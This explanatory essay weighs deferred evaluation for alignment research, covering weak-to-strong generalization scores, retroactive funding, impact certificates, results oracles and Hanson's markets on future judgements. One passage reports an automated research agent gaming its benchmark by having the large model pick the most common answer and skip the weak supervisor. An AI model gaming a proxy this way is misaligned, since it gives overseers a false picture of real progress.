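# Paying for research after its value is known: retroactive funding, impact certificates and markets on later judgements

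## What is deferred evaluation, and why might alignment research need it?

Deferred evaluation means grading or rewarding work based on an assessment made well after the work ends. It is most appealing when the people who hand out grants, jobs and prizes cannot yet tell good work from bad. This is often true of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Take a researcher who proposes a method for supervising AI systems much more capable than today's. Nobody has such a system, so nobody can run the decisive test. Researchers stage the problem at a smaller scale instead, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model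 stands in for human supervisors and the large one for an AI that has outgrown them. Separately, they trained the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The score is the share of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the large model covers under weak supervision:

performance gap recovered = (weakly supervised large model − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

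If the small model gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80% and the weakly supervised large model gets 70%, the score is 0.5.

By April 2026 the score had come close to its maximum on one task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing their own ideas and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their own implementation, and they tried only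 one idea, so the failure is weak evidence against the agents' methods. The 0.97 is also weak evidence that any of these methods would help people supervise an AI far more capable than they are. A grant committee in 2026 would have had to guess whether the work would become a foundation of safe AI or remain a curiosity about two small models.

### Why alignment research is hard to grade at the time

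The first difficulty is that the systems that matter most do not exist yet. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because they write out their intentions in their reasoning. Later systems may differ in important ways. Burns and colleagues point out that a future model will probably have a detailed picture of human behaviour, which may make it easy to copy its supervisors' errors, whereas the large model in their experiment may have had no such picture of the small model that supervised it. Waiting to try a method on the later systems themselves is dangerous because a failure could be catastrophic. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*,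 a colleague of Bowkis compares the problem to drug trials. Giving the drug to patients tests it directly, but if it fails, the patients have already taken it. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients. Research on AI capabilities seldom faces such a sharp trade-off, because a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score or a loss of money.

The second difficulty is that the tests available now are proxies. Researchers run honesty tests, study models they have trained to misbehave, and probe the internal activity of networks. Somebody must then judge how far the results bear on a much more capable system, and Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten known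 failures, acknowledges that its benchmarks and automated audits are only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and that the gains were not tested after extensive further training on other tasks. Agents can also game proxies. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the large model to pick it, skipping the small model. Even without gaming, computing the performance gap recovered requires the correct answers, and nobody will have those for tasks that people cannot check. Everyday use does not supply the missing evidence either. *Scalable oversight* means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols for this in production.

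Some alignment research is much easier to grade than this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. "Number-go-up" research is judged by whether a metric improved. In normal science, experiments and mathematics settle most disputes, while people can evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it. He regards a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly hopeful about evaluating it. The case for deferral is strongest for conceptual work, though these categories can overlap. The weak-to-strong score is a precise number, but the claim that it matters for far more capable AI is conceptual.

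In most sciences, much of the evaluation happens over time, as later work exposes mistakes. Physics has made mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues credit its progress to iteration, in which people build on a hypothesis, find that it fails, and revise it. They argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Deferred evaluation does not solve this problem, since a verdict in 2036 would come too late to stop a company from releasing a system in 2030 based on bad research. It can only affect what people work on and whom funders back in the meantime.

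### Value, credit and the later judge

The *ex ante* value of a piece of research is what it was worth in expectation when it began, and its *ex post* value is what it turned out to be worth. Suppose the supervision method had a one in ten chance of working on far more capable systems, and would be worth $10 million if it did. Its ex ante value was then $1 million. Its ex post value will be either $10 million or nothing, and we can't tell from either result whether starting the project was sensible.

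Even in hindsight, it can also be unclear how much of the value to credit to the researcher. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work, which can only be estimated. If a rival team would have published the same method three months later, the first team's counterfactual impact is a three-month head start, however important the method proves. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues gave the AI agents no separate starting directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches, so removing any one of them would probably have made little difference.

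The *later judge* is the person, panel or AI system whose future assessment settles the reward or the forecast. *Resolution* is the ruling that determines what a forecast or market pays. The question "Was this good work?" is too vague to settle a bet. "Will a panel of five named researchers, meeting in 2036, place this method among the ten most useful alignment results of 2026?" is specific enough, although much of the difficulty then lies in choosing the five researchers.

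A *prediction market* trades contracts on such questions. If a contract that pays $1 if the panel says yes sells for 30 cents, the traders together put the chance of a yes at roughly 30%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain ten cents on each contract they buy, and buying pushes the price up, while someone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to sell. The price is only an approximate guide to the probability, because few people may be trading and because a buyer who must wait ten years for the dollar will offer less than they would for immediate payment.

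### Paying later and predicting the later verdict

In *retroactive funding*, a funder waits until the results are in, decides what past work was worth and then pays for it. The main argument for this, which Matuschak makes in *Retroactive public goods funding*, is that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. The notes discuss a 2021 proposal from Optimism, a company in the Ethereum cryptocurrency world, and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder. Under their plan, a well-funded body called the "results oracle" commits in advance to rewarding projects that have delivered value. Matuschak compares this to the sale of a start-up, which rewards the founders once the company has proved valuable.

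The alternative is for forecasters or traders to predict now what the judge will later conclude. Their estimate can be used as a grade straight away. A university could hire on the basis of it, or a foundation could give a grant. The eventual verdict settles the forecasters' bets, and the researcher need not receive anything from it. The verdict can be as distant as in one version that has markets on what historians will conclude a century from now.

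A retroactive funder doesn't have to forecast the value of research, but the money and the evaluation both come late. Predicting the later evaluation gives an estimate immediately, but the estimate is only as accurate as the forecasters and helps the researcher only once someone acts on it.

An *impact market* combines the two. Investors finance projects by buying impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a piece of work, and hope to sell them later to a *retro funder*, who promises or chooses to pay for past work. The EA Forum's *Certificates of Impact* traces these certificates to a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If investors see a 30% chance that a retro funder will one day pay $100,000 for a certificate, and no chance of any other sale, it is worth at most about $30,000 to them now. The researcher gets money to spend today, and the price is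 also a forecast of the funder's later judgement. Matuschak describes the same effect for "project tokens" that the oracle has offered to buy at a minimum price. If that minimum may rise as the project's value becomes clear, a buyer who expects the rise will pay more than the oracle currently offers.

### Institutions that already wait

Science has long used delayed judgement to varying degrees. Peer review involves very little delay, since referees usually judge a manuscript before publication. Tenure committees look back over several years of a scholar's work and can reward it with a permanent job. Inducement prizes promise money to whoever later passes a stated test, as the British Parliament did in 1714 for a way of finding longitude at sea.

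The major machine-learning conferences give test-of-time awards to papers from ten years earlier. ICLR (2026) chose two papers from its 2016 meeting, one on generating images and one on learning continuous control, such as steering a robot arm. NeurIPS (2025) chose a 2015 paper on detecting objects in images. By then, other papers had cited it more than 56,700 times, and one of its four authors had died.

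Nobel prizes usually take longer still. According to *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, a 2023 Scientific American article, almost half of science laureates now wait more than 20 years after the discovery, and the average wait over the preceding decade was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine. *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026) reports that all three science prizes that year went to work done two to four decades earlier. The physics prize is the closest parallel to the alignment case. In 1988, Francis Halzen sketched a way of using Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. The resulting observatory made the first detections of high-energy neutrinos in 2013, and the prize followed in 2026, according to *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026). Showing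 that the idea worked took 25 of those 38 years, and no committee could have confirmed it sooner. The prize also came too late to pay for the observatory, so other money had to fund the project.

### What any such scheme needs

Deferred evaluation requires a competent later judge, a payer who keeps the promise, someone who can anticipate the verdict, and money for the researcher in the meantime.

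The judge has to know more than today's referees. For the supervision method, that probably means someone who has worked with far more capable systems and can find out which methods their developers relied on. Time alone does not make a judge competent. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. So a panel that met in 1880 to reward the best physics of 1860 might well have paid for aether theory.

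The payer's promise has to hold until the judgement is made. A foundation that makes a promise in 2026 may have new trustees, other priorities or no money by 2036. Forecasters depend on the promise as much as researchers do, because nobody has a reason to trade carefully in a market that never pays its winners.

A future verdict can influence what happens today only if someone can anticipate it. In a prediction market the traders have to do this, in an impact market the investors do, and under plain retroactive funding the researchers do when they choose what to work on. If none of them can tell which methods the panel of 2036 will favour, the price is noise and the promised reward works like a lottery ticket. This need for predictability conflicts with the need for a better-informed judge, because the more the verdict rests on facts that nobody has yet, the harder it is to foresee. Deferred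 evaluation therefore has most to offer where some people can already see which work is good but the usual graders ignore them, perhaps because the graders follow fashion or count publications. Where nobody has that knowledge yet, forecasters can still give honest odds, but they cannot pick out the winner.

Finally, the researcher has to pay bills before anyone judges the work. The money can come from a salary, an ordinary grant or an investor who takes on the risk. Even the short experiment by Wen and colleagues cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, all due in 2026 regardless of what a panel might decide ten years later.

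## How can a payment made afterwards finance work beforehand?

A payment due in 2036 can cover a salary in 2026 only if somebody advances the cash. That person needs to own something the eventual payer will want to buy. The impact certificates Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 are one such asset, and several later schemes build on his proposal.

### Certificates of impact

Anyone who does something good can declare that a certificate for it exists and that they own it. Christiano calls this minting, and a sentence at the end of a blog post is enough. Users of the system then treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the good deed. The owner can keep, divide, barter or sell it, and a buyer can resell it. Buyers should honour a certificate only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate exists for the same work. They usually have to trust the issuer on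 both points, much as grant-makers do.

A funder should be willing to pay as much for a certificate as they would have paid to make the same thing happen. In Christiano's example, investors pay to develop a malaria vaccine. If it works, the developers give them shares of the certificate, which the investors offer to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. If developing the vaccine would have been worth $50 million to the philanthropist, knowing what they know now, that is the most they should pay, whether it cost $5 million or $45 million to develop. Another philanthropist with different values may reach a different figure.

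In theory, a certificate's price settles at the cost of producing a little more of the same good. If certificates for replicating an experiment sell for $15,000 and one more replication costs $10,000, people will run more replications. If they sell for $7,000, funders will buy them instead of commissioning new replications. The drawback is that funders also pay the market price to researchers who would have done the work anyway. Christiano's example is high-energy physicists who produce some cosmology along the way and could charge cosmology funders for it. He guesses that many cheap opportunities to do good go unused, and that getting people to take them matters more than avoiding some overpayment.

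Certificates still exist, mostly in the cryptocurrency world. Gitcoin's *Impact Certificates (Hypercerts)* (2026) describes a standard format that records who did what, for whom, when and with what impact. But in some sales that resemble Christiano's proposal, the buyer pays for the prospect of good work, as an ordinary donor does. *Certificate of impact*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, describes one such sale, an auction in which the investor Paul Graham bid about $5.23 million for a charity's digital token.

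### What the Impact Purchase bought

In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher who has written on the future of AI, offered to spend $10,000 on completed projects over ten rounds. They made the offer in *USD10k of experimental EA funding* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Each seller could sell up to half of their project's impact and named an asking price, the smallest sum for which they would undo the good the project had done. An auction then compared the asking prices with the buyers' estimates. Ben Kuhn, one of the sellers, explains that his asking price affected whether he made a sale but not what he received, so he had no reason to inflate it.

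Christiano and Grace made these purchases in the first three rounds:

| Round | Work | Share bought | Price | Implied price of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kuhn's blog post on donation matching | 50% | $600 | $1,200 |
| 1 | Oliver Habryka's organisation of parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel | 3% | $400 | about $13,300 |
| 2 | Founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne | 1/70 | $1,000 | $70,000 |
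| 3 | The same group | 1/70 | $1,700 | $119,000 |

*Impact purchase first round results* values Kuhn's blog post at $600 in extra donations. It estimates that the movement raised about $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that a full understanding of matching would add $6,000 a year. It credits the post with perhaps a thirtieth of that understanding and counts three years of benefit, which gives $6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600. It warns that such figures serve only to rank the projects. *Impact purchase round 2* puts the local community's impact in Melbourne at $100,000 a year for at least five years and credits a tenth of it to the formal group, based on a "vague intuitive feeling". That gives $50,000 over five years, but the final figure was $70,000.

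Other buyers joined in the third round, and their prices differed widely. Owen Cotton-Barratt bought a third of Kuhn's post from Christiano and Grace for $400, the same rate they had paid. He also paid $200 for 0.4% of the Melbourne group, which valued the whole at $50,000, less than half the valuation Christiano and Grace were paying in the same round. The submission closest to alignment research, a thesis chapter on the complexity of human values, found no buyer in these rounds. Christiano and Grace were too unsure of its content to value it in detail. Another participant rated it quite highly, after estimating what it would cost a research institute to produce something similar. All of them were looking at a finished text, so knowing that the work had been done did not settle what it was worth.

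By the time of *Final Round of the Impact Purchase*, Christiano and Grace had spent $5,000 and planned to spend the rest that December. A commenter asked why they paid full price, arguing that if the scheme makes each project only 10% more likely, a buyer should pay 10% of its value. That would avoid spending money on work that would have happened anyway, but it would weaken the incentive for the next project. Kuhn thinks the buyers were mainly paying for this incentive, which he said would disappear if they stopped at the end of the year and nobody replaced them.

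Every project was already complete, so the Impact Purchase did not finance any of them, but it could finance what the sellers did next. Ryan Carey, one of the two founders of the Melbourne group, said the money would help him teach himself machine learning. He later appeared on Christiano's list of alignment grants.

### A contract that turns into a sale

Those grants included an optional version of the same idea. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers about $10,000 a month, usually for one month to a year. When the money ran out, a researcher could ask him how much, in hindsight, he would have paid for the work. After seeing the figure, the researcher could either take the ordinary arrangement, in which nobody formally divides the credit, or sell up to half of the credit and renew the funding.

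In Christiano's example, Alice receives $60,000 for six months. He then values her output at $300,000, and she sells 30% of the credit for $90,000. The original $60,000 now counts as ordinary funding for her next six months, so she has received $150,000 for the year. If he had valued the first six months at $100,000, she might have declined to sell, since even half of the credit would have brought her only $50,000.

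The arrangement solves the cash problem by paying an advance and letting later rewards finance later work. It suits a researcher who produces something that a funder can assess every few months. But the assessment still comes early. Six months after Alice starts, Christiano can read what she has written and judge whether it is good by today's standards. He has no more access than before to the highly capable systems on which her ideas may depend, so he is still mostly uncertain whether her work will matter.

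### Why the shares of credit must add up to 100%

After the sale, Alice should credit herself with 70% of the good she did in those six months, and the funder with 30%. Christiano reasons that the money she received could have gone to other alignment projects, so claiming all of the impact would ignore the good it could have done there.

Double counting impact can lead people into bad projects. Suppose a project would do $100,000 worth of good. It needs $60,000 from a funder and six months from a researcher, who could otherwise do $60,000 worth of good in that time. Neither can do it alone, so the counterfactual impact of each is the full $100,000. If both claim all of it, each sees $100,000 of good for $60,000 and they go ahead, although together they give up $120,000. If they split the credit equally, each sees only $50,000 of good for $60,000, so they look for something better. Any other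 split that adds up to 100% would also give at least one of them less than $60,000 of credit.

The same rule protects buyers. If Alice could sell 30% of her work to each of five funders, she would collect $450,000 for something worth $300,000. Kuhn accepts that readers may keep giving him all the praise for his blog post, but in his view the public record of the sale matters because it stops him from selling more than 100% of the post.

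Deciding what each person's share should be is harder, and much research is joint work that raises this problem. Christiano points out in *Altruistic equity allocation* that charities already divide credit informally. When a charity says it is short of money, it is telling donors that their contribution counts for a lot. The organisers of the Impact Purchase let people sell their part of a joint project, but warned that they might pay $10 for a cake and only $2 for providing the ingredients and $3 for the labour, because they did not know how to divide the credit.

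Some credit also cannot be transferred. In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander notes that if a biologist cures malaria and sells the certificate, Harvard will not make the buyer head of its biology department. One solution, which he attributes to Ben Hoffman, is to sell only the credit for funding the project and leave the scientists with the credit for the science. *Impact Shares For Speculative Projects* (2022), written by a founder, calls for something closer to start-up shares, where backers receive a percentage of the project that they can sell later.

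### What an investor should pay

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later used certificates in his own grants programme. He illustrated the pricing with a proposed AI safety conference. A fund would give the conference $20,000 and thinks it has a 50% chance of going well, but an investor puts up the money instead. If the conference goes well, the fund buys the certificate for $40,000, because a success is worth twice as much as a 50% chance of one. If it goes badly, the investor gets nothing.

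The investor's break-even price follows directly:

break-even price = probability of success × later payment

Here it is 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000. An investor who shares the fund's view expects to make nothing, so has no reason to take the risk. One who knows the organisers well and puts the chance at 80% values the certificate at $32,000 and expects to gain $12,000. One who puts it at 30% values the certificate at $12,000 and does not buy. Under this rule, investors can expect to profit only when they know something the funder does not.

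If the fund's 50% estimates are right on average, paying afterwards saves it no money per success, because ordinary grants would also cost it $40,000, in two payments of $20,000. With the later payment, it doesn't pay for failures and may see good conferences that it would have overlooked, but the investor keeps the whole profit from knowing more. A lower payment would share that profit. In one of Alexander's examples, projects cost $1 million each and a quarter of them succeed, so a funder who picks alone spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million leaves both better off.

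Investors can also bear risks that researchers cannot. In his *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), Vitalik Buterin imagines a 20-year-old developer choosing between a $100,000 salary and unpaid work for the public good. The unpaid work has a 50% chance of earning a retroactive reward and, independently, a 30% chance of leading to a good job, which leaves a 35% chance of getting nothing. If the funder gave the same number of rewards but steered them towards people who had not found a good job, the chance of getting nothing would fall to 20%. That reduction matters a lot to the developer but hardly at all to an investor with small stakes in many projects. Buterin favours giving needy projects a little priority, but thinks that a project's effect on the world should come first. If investors have already paid the developer's salary, the funder has less need to consider anyone's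 finances.

### The results oracle

*Certificate of impact* describes the results oracle in Optimism and Buterin's 2021 plan as a decentralised autonomous organisation, usually a group whose members vote on how to spend a shared fund held in software. The oracle offers to buy project tokens, which, according to Matuschak, go first to the people who help create the project.

Alexander describes the oracle's offer as a price floor. If it values a project at $5 million, anyone can sell the oracle 1% of the project for $50,000, or one of 10,000 tokens for $500. Without a floor, a funder with few rivals could get token holders to undercut one another. Before the oracle sets the floor, a token's value depends on what buyers expect the floor to be. If they see a 20% chance of a $500 floor and otherwise expect nothing, each token is worth $100, and selling all 10,000 raises $1 million for the work.

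The proposal was aimed at software that many people use and nobody pays for. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* mentions projects that cannot charge their users because they need to stay neutral. Much alignment research also lacks paying customers, but its usefulness takes longer to become visible, and the scheme relies heavily on judges being able to see it. Buterin's premise that hindsight makes agreement easier, repeated in Optimism's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, is convincing for software that thousands of people already run, or for Alexander's example of penicillin. But judges also need to know enough to assess finished work. Buterin discusses a Chinese-language website about Ethereum that none of the voters in Optimism's first round was well placed to assess, because hardly any read Chinese and none was close to the community it served. A panel can also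 agree and be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether. If nobody has yet tried an alignment method on a highly capable system, any judgement of its usefulness is still a forecast.

### Who keeps the surplus?

If a project costs $1 million and everyone expects it to do $5 million worth of good, a funder who gives a grant pays $1 million, and the remaining $4 million is surplus for the funder and the people it wants to help. If the funder instead pays $5 million for the certificate afterwards, somebody else collects the $4 million. In Alexander's analysis, who collects it depends on how the founders sell their shares. If they sell 10,000 shares at $100 each, just enough to cover their costs, the first buyers can resell them for almost $500 each without having contributed any insight. If the founders auction the shares, they take the surplus.

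He was torn over whether founders should get rich in this way. High rewards might attract brilliant people who would otherwise go into business. But he gives the example of an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure engineer's salary, though foundations might value them at $10 million a year. Paying for value could cost more than ten times as much for the same work. Some potential funders told him that they could just pay less.

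Paying according to cost, as in the conference example, avoids this but fails for long shots. Suppose a funder thinks a $10,000 research project has a 1% chance of success and would be worth $100,000 if it succeeded. Dividing the cost by the probability gives a payment of $1 million, ten times what the success is worth. The funder should pay at most $100,000. An investor who sees a 20% chance of success would still back the project for that payment, since 0.2 × $100,000 is twice the cost. The funder loses nothing by paying full value, because it would never have made a grant for the project beforehand.

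A sensible compromise is therefore to make ordinary grants to projects whose value the funder can already see, and leave the rest to investors. *ACX Grants 2024*, the page for Alexander's grants round on the online funding platform Manifund, describes this order. Alexander awarded direct grants first, and only the projects he had passed over could seek investors. Most of the obviously good projects had been funded by then, so investors had to find merit he had missed.

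Founders still have to set a price. Alexander suggests an auction in which investors compete to accept a smaller share. If one offers the $1 million for 25% of the project and another for 21%, the second wins and later receives 21% of $5 million, or $1.05 million. The founder keeps the other 79% as credit but may not sell it, so most of the surplus stays with the funder. Alexander admits that founders have little reason to bargain hard over shares they cannot sell. *Impact markets made concrete*, a reply to his essay, proposes that donors hold equity in the whole organisation, as investors do in a start-up. One commenter on that proposal expects competition to raise the price, so that a charity that once sold 20% of its impact for $1 million might get $5 million for the same share.

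All these calculations assume that investors can predict the later payment. This is difficult with a fixed prize fund, because projects compete for the same money. If investors put $10 million into projects competing for $1 million, they lose 90% of their money on average, however good the projects are. A funder could instead publish a schedule of payments. Alexander's sample schedule would pay $500,000 for an important insight into alignment, comparable to named earlier ones, and $100,000 for a minor one. Investors would then know roughly what success would bring, provided that researchers agree on how important the earlier insights were. Payments under a more exact schedule, such as $1,000 for every life saved, would be easier to predict, but the funder would reward only what it had thought to measure.

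### Does the price depend on the next buyer?

In the LessWrong discussion *Certificates of Impact*, one commenter argues that certificates resemble money because nobody uses them up, as people do bread or shirts, so their value depends on people's willingness to hold them. When the price rises, existing holders may sell, which can delay any incentive to produce new work. When confidence falls, they may all sell at once. This could start when a charity in financial trouble has to sell its holdings, or when buyers discover that the organisations that check certificates have been careless, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage-backed securities. The commenter adds that something similar has already happened to carbon credits.

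People replying in the discussion point out that anyone who can produce a certificate for less than its price will profit, whether or not the buyer uses it up. A philanthropist who cannot resell a certificate is also no worse off than one who made a grant, since either way the money has been spent and the good has been done. If buyers come to doubt the work behind many certificates, the price should fall, just as donations to a discredited charity should.

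This answers the objection for a philanthropist who buys a certificate to keep it. But an investor who paid $20,000 for the conference certificate has no use for it unless a funder wants it later. Certificates can finance work in advance only by attracting such investors, so confidence in later buyers matters most for advance funding, which is where the scheme is meant to help most. The danger grows if investors buy mainly to resell to other investors, because the price can then stop reflecting anyone's opinion of the research.

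The commenter suggested that certificates could expire, or that buyers who intend to keep them could give up the right to resell. The second rule would suit an impact market well if it applied only to the retro funder. Investors could trade a certificate until the funder bought and retired it, so old certificates wouldn't return to the market and compete with new ones. Investors would still depend on the funder's willingness to pay, but they would no longer have to worry that it might sell its whole collection.

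## How can a judgement a century away give a grade today?

An impact certificate works only if a funder eventually buys it, but a market on the judgements of future historians needs no such buyer. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed several designs for these markets. He began with bets on scientific claims and also designed versions for scholars and for single papers or books.

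### Betting on what scientists will eventually accept

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Hanson complains that universities reward researchers for being popular with their colleagues rather than for being right. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Wegener died an outcast in 1930, and geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s. Under Hanson's scheme, which he called idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market on his theory, to be settled by a panel of geologists a century later. He could have offered odds that implied at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who thought the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave that estimate unchallenged. As the evidence improved, the price would have risen, and Wegener or his children could have sold their bets at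 a profit without waiting for the panel.

Selling early also lets a market pay for research. In another of Hanson's stories, a foundation that wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino spends millions subsidising bets on it, so it doesn't have to decide which laboratory deserves a grant. Traders put the chance that the mass exceeds a certain threshold at 4%. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment which shows that the chance is at most 0.1%. It quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells once the price has fallen to 0.7%, making $400,000.

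Broader claims are harder to settle. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, a 2014 restatement of the idea, Hanson suggests betting on what academics will agree about a claim in a century or two. The bets stand only if there is a strong consensus by then. He sees this condition as an advantage, because the subsidy then goes to questions that research can answer. Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, objects that this requires trusting opinions that may be mistaken, and that consensus is especially hard to organise in young fields like AI safety. Klett instead proposes markets on broad ideas that never settle. Researchers who run a market on their own experiment must bet their profits for or against a broader idea, depending on their results. No judge is needed, but the price of the idea then depends entirely on what later traders will pay, which was also the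 worry about impact certificates.

Even a firm consensus on a claim does not determine what grade the people who worked on it should get. Geologists can agree that continents move without agreeing on how much Wegener's work contributed.

### From claims to scholars and single works

Hanson came to doubt that universities would pay much for accuracy. He took it as a bad sign that few journals wanted market estimates of which submissions would replicate. He thinks academics and their patrons have a stronger desire for a trusted way to tell which scholars are good, so *Intellectual Prestige Futures* proposes a market on each scholar. In the distant future, historians would rank a random 1% of the scholars against one another, and the contracts on those scholars would pay according to rank.

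The payment can rise steeply near the top. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a scholar ranks in the top 1% and $1 otherwise. The contract for a scholar with a 5% chance of reaching the top 1% is worth about $6, even if they would otherwise rank near the bottom. The contract for a reliably good colleague with no chance of reaching the top 1% is worth $1. A hiring committee that followed these prices would take more chances on unusual people.

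Hanson suspected that academics would dislike a system that openly ranked them, so he also proposed markets on their papers and books. Adding up the values of a person's works would still give a total for that person. *Shoulda-Listened Futures* proposes selling this version to authors who believe the world has wrongly ignored them. An author pays perhaps $20 and soon gets a market estimate of how posterity will judge the work. Half the money pays for a possible evaluation by historians, and half sets up and subsidises the market.

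The operator invests the evaluation fee for a century while people trade. Historians then fully evaluate a randomly chosen 1% of the works (a *random audit*), and contracts on those works pay according to the grades. For the other 99%, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. Traders today are therefore estimating the grade each work would get if it were audited, so every work has an estimate today, including those no historian will ever read.

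### How ten dollars can pay for an audit

At a return of 3% a year after inflation, $1 grows to about $19 in a century, so a $10 fee grows to about $192. Since only one work in a hundred needs an audit, each audit can draw on a hundred fees, or about $19,200. Hanson rounds this to $20,000. In general:

money per audit = fee × (1 + return)^years ÷ share of works audited

The result depends heavily on the return and the wait:

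| Real return | Wait | Money per audited work, from a $10 fee and 1% audits |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100 years | $339,000 |
| 3% | 100 years | $19,200 |
| 1% | 100 years | $2,700 |
| 3% | 30 years | $2,400 |
| 3% | 10 years | $1,300 |

*How To Fund Prestige Science* uses a 30-year wait as its example and suggests a shorter one if science speeds up. For alignment research, ten years may be a long time. Over ten years, interest adds only about a third to the fee, so the operator would have to charge more or audit fewer works.

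In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, Hanson budgets $5 million for six professors to spend six years on expert analysis, or about $139,000 per professor per year. At that rate, a $20,000 audit could pay for seven weeks of a professor's time. But professors' pay will probably rise too, and if it grows by 1.5% a year after inflation, it will be more than four times as high in a century. The same money will then buy less than two weeks. That may still be enough to read one paper and trace its influence, especially if historians study related works together and have better tools, as Hanson expects.

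Hanson had used lotteries to save on judging since 1990. In his example, two people bet a total of $10 on whether it will rain, the meteorologist who would settle the bet charges $5, and the rules allow only 10% of the pot for judging. The market can gamble the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50, 10% of which would pay the meteorologist. If the gamble fails, the bets become worthless. *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (Hanson, 1993) applies this to research prizes by turning $10,000 into a 1% chance of a $1 million prize. The later schemes spare traders the extra gamble by returning their stakes.

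### Why the draw has to be random

The price of a conditional contract reflects what traders expect in the cases where the condition holds. If historians chose which works to audit, the audited works would be unrepresentative. Suppose an obscure paper has a 5% chance of being important, and historians would grade it 90 out of 100 if it were important and 10 if not. Its expected grade is 14. But if historians audit every important paper and only 1% of the unimportant ones, the chance that this paper is important, given that it is audited, is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 84%. Traders would therefore price it at about 77, and nearly every obscure paper would look important.

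A random draw doesn't depend on a paper's quality, so traders learn nothing about that quality when the paper is picked. The expected grade given an audit therefore equals the expected grade overall, and the price stays at 14. This still holds if authors can pay more for a higher chance of an audit, as Hanson allows, because traders can see the fee and take it into account before they bet.

One of his refinements reintroduces a small distortion. He suggests fixing the amount spent on each audit and letting the number of audits depend on how well the investments do. Suppose a work would deserve a grade of 80 in a rich future and 20 in a poor one, and the two are equally likely. If historians can afford three times as many audits in the rich future, the price will be 65 instead of 50. Works that matter most in prosperous futures would therefore be priced too high. Auditing a fixed share of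 works avoids this, but then the money available for each audit depends on how well the investments do.

### Paying traders to be accurate

Few people will research an obscure paper to bet on it unless somebody pays them. Adding money to the betting pot doesn't help, as Hanson points out in *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, because anyone who puts money in gets a share whether or not they have learned anything. He would instead subsidise an automated *market maker*, a program that always offers to buy or sell, at prices that depend on what people have already bought. On balance it loses money only when traders move the price towards the eventual answer. The market can also work with a single trader.

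Hanson's best-known design for this is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out in detail. Gao, Chen and Pennock, in *Betting on the Real Line*, give a convenient form. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and each contract pays $1 if its outcome happens. Let q₁ to q_N be the numbers of contracts that traders hold on each outcome. The market maker keeps track of

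C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

and charges a trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of contract i at any moment is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

The patron chooses b, and moving the price takes more money when b is larger. If all N outcomes start at the same price, the patron can lose at most b × ln N.

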